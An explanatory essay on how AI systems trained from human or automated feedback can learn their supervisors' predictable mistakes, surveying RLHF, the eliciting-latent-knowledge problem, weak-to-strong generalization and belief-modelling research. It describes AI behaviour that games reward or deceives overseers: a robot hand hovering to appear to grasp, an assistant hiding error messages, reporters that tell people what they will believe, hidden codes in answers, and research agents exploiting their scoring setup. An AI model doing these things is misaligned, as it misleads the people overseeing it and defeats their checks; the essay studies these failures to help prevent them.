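# When an AI models its supervisors' mistakes: correction and exploitation

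## What it means for an AI to model its supervisors' mistakes

Developers train many AI systems, including chatbots, partly on judgements of how well the system has done. A supervisor is any person or system whose judgement trains or checks an AI, such as a paid worker who picks the better of two answers, a program that runs tests on code, or a second language model that scores the first one's output. Supervisors make mistakes, and some of these follow a pattern. An AI that learns to predict its supervisor's judgements well will learn the pattern too. The AI's supervisor model is whatever it has learned that predicts those judgements, including the mistaken ones. A blind spot is a kind of case in which the supervisor makes predictable mistakes.

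Someone who knows about another person's blind spot can correct for it or exploit it. A student who notices that an examiner skims the middle pages of an essay can move the main argument to the front, where the examiner will read it, or put the weakest argument in the middle. Similarly, an AI corrects when it uses its knowledge of a supervisor's errors to work out what the supervisor wants, or to show the supervisor the error. It exploits when its behaviour gains approval through those errors, whether or not it intends this.

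### How people's judgements train an AI

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and at this stage it continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a model at this stage that was given the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with other politicians, an executive order and a note on the calendar. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further training. The part of this training that relies most directly on people's opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards outputs that people, or a system that predicts people's ratings, rate highly.

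Lambert describes three steps of training. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions. People then judge samples of its output, and the developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

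The judgements can be ratings of single outputs or comparisons between two. Comparisons spare the rater the trouble of holding a numerical scale steady over hundreds of items, but they have to become scores somehow. The usual method gives each output a score r and assumes that a person prefers output A to output B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

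The method took its present form in 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Contractors compared clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds each time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model scored the rest, so it applied whatever it had learned from those 900 comparisons, including any mistakes, to many hours of behaviour that nobody watched.

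Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This is the simplest kind of supervisor model. The error rate is the same in every case, so the modeled supervisor has no blind spots.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it beside training on worked examples and training on "verifiable rewards", where the reward depends on whether the answer passes a correctness check. People are still involved. The AI company Anthropic reported in its public documentation for Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, that it engages workers through data platforms to help improve its models, including by choosing the outputs they prefer.

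### What people want, what they approve and what training pays

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that people can easily conflate when they speak of "human feedback": what people truly want from the model, what an individual person approves under a time limit, and what the training signal rewards.

Wen and colleagues' programming task shows how far what people approve can differ from what they want. People want a program that works, and the researchers measured this with an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people under no time pressure. To measure approval, they gave students of computer science and electronic engineering ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The students could write and run tests, and in a pilot study they wrote 2.4 on average, all of them simple. The researchers therefore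 built a training signal to imitate the students, which was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, this signal correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two students. Actual correctness predicted the students' verdicts less well than the signal did, with a correlation of only 0.49.

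(Even "what people truly want" is a stand-in here. The 34 tests, and the answer key in the researchers' parallel reading task, come from people as well, only from people with more time.)

The training signal can differ from human approval, which is a separate problem from approval differing from the truth. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models and three AI judges, which are language models that score another model's output. The automatic scorers disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, barely more than chance. Yet the reward models disagreed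 with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs.

A system that exploits an error of this second kind may not deceive anyone. A padded answer can score well with a reward model and still annoy the person who reads it. Wen and colleagues consider such cases less harmful because people can see the fault and reject the output. Cases are harder when the reward model has learned a mistake that people also make, because the output then scores well and people accept it.

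Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide once it becomes a target. Wen and colleagues apply this to RLHF, where human approval becomes a less reliable guide to quality once training optimises for it.

### Why supervisors err, and which errors follow a pattern

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists reasons why human evaluations go wrong. Evaluators sometimes cannot see everything that matters. They have limited time and attention, and those paid per item have a reason to cut corners. Some work is also too hard for them to judge. In one experiment the paper cites, people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. Evaluators also have biases and misconceptions, and a confident tone can persuade them. Volunteers are not obviously better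 than paid workers. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may vote without reading both answers, or may judge by length, tone or formatting.

It is hard to measure how often this happens. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared a widely used set of human preferences with the preferences of eight reward models. For more than a quarter of the items, at most three of the eight models agreed with the human choice. The researchers then had three new annotators review a sample. Among the cases where all eight models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label, 64% were clear mislabelling. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked what else to try, and the original rater preferred an answer that suggested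 board games again to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. The figure of more than a quarter measures how often the models disagreed with the human choice, which was not always a mistake. Some of the disputed questions were matters of taste, and the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a panel of reward models may be an unreliable check on human labels.

The pattern of supervisors' errors matters more for correction and exploitation than the error rate. If 101 raters judge the same output and each is independently wrong 30% of the time, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. If all 101 instead watch through the same badly placed camera, they will tend to be wrong together, and adding another thousand raters who use that camera would not help. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* makes the same point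 in statistical terms.

According to the 2026 guide, random error makes a measurement less reliable, while systematic error can produce misleading conclusions even from large samples.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the argument to RLHF. They argue that if stress or fatigue biases many raters in the same direction, averaging their ratings will not remove the bias, and it may enter the learned reward. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no measurements of stressed raters. The general mechanism has firmer support. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which raters' preference for agreement enters the reward and optimisation then amplifies it.

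A blind spot also depends on the learner as well as the supervisor, because the AI must be able to pick up the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that, for a simple class of learners, a student inherits only the parts of a supervisor's error that it can represent.

### The robot hand

The best-known example of an evaluators' blind spot in this field comes from the 2017 work on human preferences, in which researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people judge videos of its attempts. The hand instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that, as OpenAI reported, "it only appeared to be grasping it". The evaluators could not judge depth from the flat image, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easy to estimate.

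Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real attempt to grasp the ball succeeds 60% of the time, and that viewers give it 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. Hovering in front of the ball never results in a grasp, but it leaves viewers 80% convinced that the ball was grasped, and they always give it 0.8.

| Behaviour | Average approval | Balls actually grasped |
|---|---|---|
| Real attempt | 0.6 | 60% |
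| Hovering | 0.8 | 0% |

Suppose a robot hand that only hovers convinces viewers 80% of the time that it is grasping an object, while a real attempt succeeds 60% of the time. A system that maximises approval will hover. Real attempts would have to succeed more than 80% of the time to win more approval, and the hand gets no practice at grasping while it hovers. If white lines help viewers see the difference, so that hovering convinces them only 10% of the time, the same system will go back to grasping.

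A corrector starts from the same 0.8 but takes into account that viewers at this camera angle are 80% convinced that the hand holds the ball. If they value a grasp at v and anything else at nothing, they will score hovering at 0.8 × v. They gave it 0.8, so v is 1. The viewers value grasping, and hovering is worth nothing to them because it involves no grasp. The corrector therefore attempts the grasp, although it expects less approval for that than for hovering.

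The corrector needs more information than the approval-maximiser. An approval-maximiser can learn to hover by trial and error, using only the score and without any notion of what viewers believe. The corrector has to know why the score is 0.8. If the viewers had seen that the hand was only hovering, and liked that as a good start, they might have given the same 0.8, and hovering would then really be worth 0.8 to them. A corrector that wrongly assumed they had been fooled would throw away sound feedback.

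### What to do with a detected error

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes reinterpreting the feedback, as the corrector does, by treating a person's rating as a judgment of what the person believed had happened rather than what did happen. This requires nothing more from the supervisor, but the supervisor also learns nothing from it, and a mistaken reinterpretation may go unnoticed.

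The system could instead tell the supervisor that the camera angle hides the gap between hand and ball, and let them look again. The supervisor still makes the decision, but this takes more of their time, and the report helps only if they can check it.

An AI can also overrule its supervisor and act on its own judgement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes a mild form of this in training. Researchers trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels and added a loss term that reinforced the strong model's confidence in its own predictions, even where they disagreed with the labels. Overruling gains the most when the AI is right, but it also removes the supervisor's check on the AI when the AI is wrong.

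In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) ask whether designers can build agents that correct mistaken assumptions "instead of gaming them". There are four competing views on how to do this. The first is that developers should explicitly model supervisors' mistakes and correct for them when learning from feedback. The second is that developers should keep knowledge of people out of the system, so that it has little basis for predicting supervisors' blind spots. The third is that they should reward AI systems for exposing errors, so that supervisors have better information when they judge. The fourth is that they should shape the model's aims, since a model that aims at what its supervisor wants could know every blind spot and use that knowledge only to correct mistakes.

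## Why approval alone cannot tell honesty from predicted approval

All four views face the same difficulty. Suppose developers train an AI to answer questions by rewarding answers its supervisors approve of, and it gets every test question right. The AI may be reporting what it has worked out about the world, or it may be predicting what its supervisors will think. Where the supervisors judge correctly, both methods produce the same answers and receive the same approval.

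Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave this problem its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center. They asked how to train an AI to report facts that it knows but its supervisors cannot see. Here, "knows" means only that the AI's internal computation keeps track of the fact and uses it to make correct predictions.

### The diamond and the camera

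In one example, an AI operates a vault's many devices to keep thieves from stealing a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but many of the AI's plans are too complicated for them to follow.

The AI contains a predictor, a network that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. This works as long as good-looking footage means the diamond is safe. But as with the robot hand, the search may find actions that look right while failing at the task, such as leaving a fake on the pedestal or making the camera show a diamond whatever happens in the room.

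More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu doubt that cameras would be enough against sophisticated plans, and they would rather not have people compete with their own security system. Their alternative relies on the predictor, which must represent the tampering somewhere if it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft. They add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer plain-language questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer were honest, people could reject a bad plan without understanding how the trick worked.

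The reporter needs training too. Labels for the hard cases would often be wrong, because people cannot tell what happened in them. Developers can instead train the reporter on easy cases, for instance by letting a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They then have to hope that the reporter stays honest on harder cases.

### Two reporters with the same score

A direct translator reports the information encoded in the predictor, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

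Suppose the predictor and the person each reason with a set of linked variables. The person has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. A direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and works out which of the person's values they match. A human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and uses them to work out what the person would believe.

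The table gives their answers to the question of whether the diamond is still in the room.

| What happens | People's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a picture over the camera, and it slips | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a picture over the camera, and the labeller misses it | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |
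| After training, a thief tampers in a way no person could detect | None | No | Yes |

In the first three cases both reporters match every label, so both have zero training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and the labels don't favour either one. In the fourth case the simulator matches the labels better. If thieves fool the labellers in 100 of 10,000 training examples, the direct translator disagrees with 100 labels and the simulator with none. Random labelling errors don't give the simulator this advantage, because neither reporter can predict them.

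The simulator need not want to please anyone. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum essay on the problem, argues that the two reporters differ in structure, not motive. On this account, the simulator reasons for itself, much as a person would, and doesn't use what the predictor has worked out. It is still dangerous, because if the vault's AI searches for plans that the reporter describes as safe, it will find the plans that fool people and exploit their blind spots without intending to deceive anyone.

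### Better labels and better simulators

Developers could try to get correct labels for harder cases by having one person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

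Christiano, Cotra and Xu reply with a refined simulator. It still uses the concepts and facts people have, but it draws the best inference it can from them instead of copying anyone's hasty reasoning. It checks all hundred flaws, finds the ninth and matches the operator's label. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics people do not know, such as a transistor quirk that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

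AI assistants could teach people more physics, which would improve the labels again, but the simulator could then use that knowledge too. To close the gap, people would have to learn everything the predictor has learned, which might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

### Penalties and their counterexamples

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, training with a penalty on some other feature should select the one that incurs the smaller penalty. But a penalty on complexity may select the human simulator if the predictor is large enough. Although the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, that model has a fixed size, while translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows and its concepts move away from people's.

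In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. The judges looked for a counterexample to each proposal, a conceivable case in which training would still select a dishonest reporter.

A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, whereas a direct translator distinguishes a safe diamond from a well-concealed theft. Several proposals used this difference. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, but a reporter can produce variety by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the footage. A stronger version rewards answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The reporter can then hide a code in its answers to questions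 the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The second AI can learn to decode and use these answers even though they tell people nothing true.

Another prize-winning proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the whole movement falls between two frames. A direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, because they are nearly the same event, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, a predictor might store its knowledge in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change to the state but a large change to the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

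Some entrants wanted to penalise reporters that use too much of the predictor's computation. The predictor presumably computes what happens to the diamond before what the camera will show, so an honest reporter could stop reading early. The counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera to show a safe diamond in every case and decides only later whether to steal it. What people will believe is then settled before the truth is, so a reporter that answers as soon as either is settled can stop sooner than the honest one. Other entrants tried to withhold the information a reporter would need to predict people, an idea that belongs to the second of the four views.

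The centre was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so its counterexamples show that a failure is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is never wrong during training. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about weather reports. Developers can check its answers about temperature or rainfall, but not about sunshine, which the reports do not record. An agent that gives the answer its evaluator would accept does as well in training as one that gives its own best guess. The theorem leaves open how often ordinary training produces an honest agent anyway, and whether methods that look inside the AI could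 do better.

### Strong students of weak teachers

Experiments can help with the question of how often. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, researchers at OpenAI put a small language model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

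share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 60% and recovers none of it.

On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when they were close in size to their supervisors, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, students usually recovered only about 10%. The researchers concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

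The researchers measured how far students copied errors by counting how often student and supervisor gave the same answer on test questions. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must be making the same mistake on at least 10% of the questions. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers because larger models have more capacity to imitate.

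The confidence loss reduced the copying further. It trains the student towards a blend of the supervisor's label and the student's own prediction, with the prediction rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the prediction carried up to 75% of the weight. Suppose, at that weight, the supervisor gives a statement a 20% probability of being true and the student's prediction rounds to "true". The target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 80%, which favours the student's answer over the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student's agreement with the supervisor fell mainly on questions that the supervisor had got wrong. The method did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it can only help where the student's prediction is better than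 the label.

These students had an advantage that future systems may lack, because nobody had trained them to predict what a small language model would say. A model trained on human writing gets a lot of practice at predicting people. The researchers tested the extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The students could then imitate the supervisor by copying the verdict, which in effect made a human simulator the easiest thing to learn. Training produced one, and the average share recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

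A related test kept the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed only the pattern of its errors. When the student could reproduce the errors exactly, it hardly improved on its supervisor. When the errors were random, it was much more accurate than the labels it learned from. Li and Cai conclude from the same effect that a supervisor that is wrong slightly more often, but in ways the student cannot represent, may produce a better student than a more accurate supervisor would.

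### Results from 2025 and 2026

Scores have risen much higher since 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents reached 97% in another five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code.

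One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, explicitly models the supervisor. It estimates how likely the weak teacher is to err on each kind of example and combines this with the strong model's own prediction using Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 30% chance of being the better one, and the teacher picks A. If, on this kind of example, the teacher picks A in 90% of cases where it is better and 10% of cases where it is worse, the chance rises to 79%. On a kind of example where the second figure is 60% instead of 10%, the chance rises only to 39%. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a simpler use of the same knowledge, in which a network predicts which of the teacher's labels are correct and the student trains only on those.

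The 97% figure needs some care because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each submission received a score computed from the correct labels. Developers would not have those labels for work that nobody can check. Some agents also exploited the set-up. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and stopped using the teacher altogether. The researchers disqualified such entries. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the error-modelling method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, and do not regard the result as a basic limit.

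Developers can also train a model without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet whose training relied instead on concepts the model had already learned, such as truthfulness. On average, it scored about as well as a version trained on human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse ones on mathematics and code. This approach removes the labellers' mistakes from the training data, but it still has to find the right concept inside the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several such methods on data in which some feature other than truth was very prominent, and all of them performed worse. What a person would believe could be such a feature, and without correct labels developers might not notice the failure.

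In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) kept the flawed supervisor but told the model about the flaw. Their model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and training often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. A label on each question stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers tested the model with a new label describing an evaluator that could not be swayed at all. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, against 47.9% for a model trained without labels. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to follow the label, while in the other three it stayed as sycophantic as before.

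The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in 2022, in which developers mark each training label with the quality of the judge who gave it, then ask the model for the labels a better judge than any in the data would give. It objected that the model may learn how labels depend on the stated quality, but training doesn't determine what it should do for a quality that never occurred. In the addition task, the model could already do the sums, so it could easily give the true answers. In the vault, the model could either report the truth or use the refined simulator, and both would look like a better judge than any in the data.

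## The first view: model the mistakes and correct for them

The first view starts from developers' hope that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than people do. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a 2015 essay, Christiano considers a system that watches what people do, infers what they want and then helps them get it. If the system only has to match an expert, it can copy the expert, and it becomes a better copy as it gets better at predicting the expert's behaviour. But a perfect copy repeats the expert's mistakes. To do better than the expert, the system has to work out which parts of the behaviour serve the expert's aims and which are errors. Christiano concludes that modelling the person's errors is the main part of the job.

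The argument also applies to ratings, since a reward model that predicted the robot-hand viewers perfectly would give hovering the same score they did, 0.8. Christiano also expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictors of human behaviour. On the first view, developers should use what those predictors learn to correct for human mistakes.

An observer who understands a person's error can sometimes learn more from it than from a correct choice. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a person who can reach either of two rewards only by passing close to a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one they prefer.

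Christiano isolates the difficulty by imagining developers who have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation. They would still have to derive a reasonable account of what the person wants from the table, and he considered this problem wide open. In narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, people behave nearly rationally and a simple account of their errors is accurate enough. He doubts that such an account will work for designing a city or running a company.

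### The noisily rational chooser

The usual account of human error assumes that people are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, after a formula from physics. They choose better options more often, but not always:

P(option i) = e^(β × value of i) / (the sum of e^(β × value) over all options)

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better options. Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0. If β is 1, the person picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If β is 3, the best option gets 95% of the choices, and if β is 0, each option gets a third. RLHF uses this formula, with two options and a β of 1, to turn comparisons into scores, so ordinary RLHF already includes a simple theory of human error.

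The Boltzmann formula sensibly implies that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. It also gives every option some probability, so one odd choice cannot rule out an otherwise good explanation. Rohin Shah, who has worked on alternatives to the formula, partly defended it in a 2020 podcast interview with Filan. In his view, a theory of choice mainly has to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, and the formula does both.

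However, the formula cannot represent a person who reliably makes the same mistake, because it always treats the best option as the most likely choice. If someone picks a worse option nine times out of ten, the formula can only fit this by giving that option a higher value. Steinhardt and Evans describe several such cases in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In one, a person walks to a café without knowing it has already closed, and a system that assumes they knew infers that they like walking. In another, a person keeps forgetting their passwords, and the system infers that they want to reset them.

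Steinhardt and Evans also calculated an example in which Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work is tedious and takes 1 unit of effort whenever she does it. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, so a rational person would do it on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day. After she has waited six days, a system that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to the finished paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she does finish, the system attributes the whole sequence to heavy noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns close to its starting value. A system that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate effort, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

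A system can predict a person's behavior well and still be wrong about what the person wants. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A system that identifies the person's real goal but misunderstands a few of the steps towards it may predict fewer days correctly.

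### When supervisors cannot see everything

The formula also assumes that people know what they are choosing between. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The people in its analysis are still noisily rational, but they see only part of what happened and choose according to what they believe happened.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI assistant installs software and the user judges it by the text on the screen. The assistant can hide error messages by redirecting them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched system is worth 0. If the user sees an error message, the rating is −5. If the screen stays blank, the user thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so the rating is −1. Hiding the message raises the rating by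 4 points, although the installation has still failed. The researchers call this deceptive inflation, behaviour that makes people overestimate the result more than they otherwise would.

An AI can also overjustify its work, which means making the outcome worse for the user to avoid being underestimated. Suppose an installation works and is worth 6, but a short report leaves the user doubtful, so the user rates the installation 4. A long log would remove the doubt but take up user time worth 1 point. The true value would then fall from 6 to 5, while the rating would rise from 4 to 5.

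Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF leads to at least one of the two whenever it selects a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is not truly the best, provided that what happened determines what people see. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The selected policy looks at least as good as the best one but is worse, so its gap must be larger, which means that people overestimate it more or underestimate it less than they do the best policy.

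A user's poor view of what the assistant does matters only because it leads to false beliefs. If the user knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, the ratings would be right on average even with a blank screen, because the user could work out what such an assistant usually achieves. Real users cannot do this, so Lang and colleagues consider a system that knows what people believe after each thing they see and uses that knowledge when it learns from their choices. In some cases, the choices then determine the value of every outcome, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. In other realistic cases, the remaining ambiguity can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad results. Their small proof-of-concept experiments showed that modelling the limited view can improve performance.

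### Reading a rating as a report of belief

That analysis gives people a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody has. In their later work, Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in features, such as whether a program runs or whether a story is scary. Every behaviour has true features and believed features, and these differ when the supervisor has misunderstood something. The person attaches a value to each feature:

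rating = sum of (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

true worth = sum of (true strength of feature × value of feature)

A belief model specifies the features and how strongly the person believes each is present in what they are shown. A system with the belief model and the ratings can solve the first equation for the values and put them into the second.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with a child who rates four stories.

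| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 contain only non-linear telling and moral lessons. Their two ratings fit only if non-linear telling is worth 2 and moral lessons are worth −1. It then follows from story 3's rating that scariness is worth 1, and from story 1's that rule-breaking is worth −2. These four ratings are enough to predict how the child would rate any other story with these features.

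In this example the child perceives the stories correctly, but supervisors can also miss something, as in another of Lang and Forré's examples, where people review code. Suppose, again with invented values, that reviewers value working code at 5 and a security flaw at −8. They rate several programs, only one of which has a security flaw. They miss the flaw and give that program a 5. A system cannot tell from these ratings what the reviewers think of security flaws. A value of −8 fits, but so do 0 and +8, and a system that settled on +8 would write vulnerable code on purpose.

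Now the reviewers rate one more working program, but they spot the flaw and give it −3. Since working code is worth 5, the flaw must be worth −8. The system can go back to the program whose flaw they missed and lower its value from 5 to −3. One flaw that people notice is enough for the system to correct its valuations for any number of flaws they miss, as long as it can identify which ones they miss. This is the strongest result in favour of the first view, because the system corrects the supervisors' mistakes even though they never learn that they were wrong.

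Several sets of values may reproduce the ratings, but this works only if they all agree on the true worth of everything the AI could do. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it meets this condition. It is guaranteed to do so if the true features of every possible behaviour can be built by scaling and adding the features that people believed were present in the things they rated. In practice, people must sometimes notice each kind of fault that matters. If they never notice a kind of fault, the ratings give no information about how bad it is.

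Prior knowledge can fill some gaps. If the child never rates story 3, the other ratings give no information about how much the child values scariness. But if the system already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to exactly the same degree, it can infer that scariness is worth 1 because moral lessons are worth −1. Three ratings are then enough.

### What a wrong belief model infers

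The corrector in the robot-hand example knew that hovering left viewers 80% convinced. Suppose a system has the same ratings, 1 for a grasp and 0.8 for hovering, but has to assume some level of conviction, q. It also allows that viewers might value hovering for its own sake, at h. The rating of hovering is then 0.8 = q × 1 + (1 − q) × h, which gives

h = (0.8 − q) / (1 − q)

Real attempts are still worth 0.6 on average.

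| Assumed conviction, q | Inferred value of hovering, h | What the hand does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (viewers see everything) | 0.8 | Hovers |
| 50% | 0.6 | Either |
| 70% | 0.33 | Tries to grasp |
| 80% (correct) | 0 | Tries to grasp |
| 90% | −1 | Tries to grasp |
| 95% | −3 | Tries to grasp |

The hand behaves well even if the assumed conviction is ten or twenty points too low, but if it is below 50%, the hand goes back to hovering. If the system overestimates how badly viewers are fooled, the inferred value quickly becomes extreme, because the formula divides by the small chance that they weren't fooled. At an assumed conviction of 95%, the system infers that hovering is three times as bad as a grasp is good, and the hand might take long detours to avoid passing in front of the ball.

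Every row of the table reproduces the rating of 0.8 exactly, so the system could never learn from more ratings of the same two behaviours that its belief model is wrong. The figure of 80% has to come from another source, such as asking viewers what they think they saw.

### Covering a belief model that nobody can write down

No one can list all the features that a real supervisor uses, so Lang and Forré look for a substitute for the true belief model. The substitute may use quite different concepts. It covers the true model if, whatever the supervisor's values are, some choice of values in the substitute reproduces both the supervisor's ratings and the true worth of every behaviour open to the AI. If the substitute is also complete, any values in it that reproduce the ratings will give the correct worth of every behaviour.

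A substitute that can represent more possibilities is more likely to cover the truth, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity. Lang and Forré show this trade-off in a tiny world of four squares, in which a hand has to press a button. The viewer looks from below and cannot tell the upper squares from the lower ones. If the substitute allows a press to be good in one position and bad in the mirror-image position, the ratings can never be used to tell which is the good one. Assuming that mirror images are equally good removes the ambiguity, and it is safe for this viewer, who does not care which way up the scene is.

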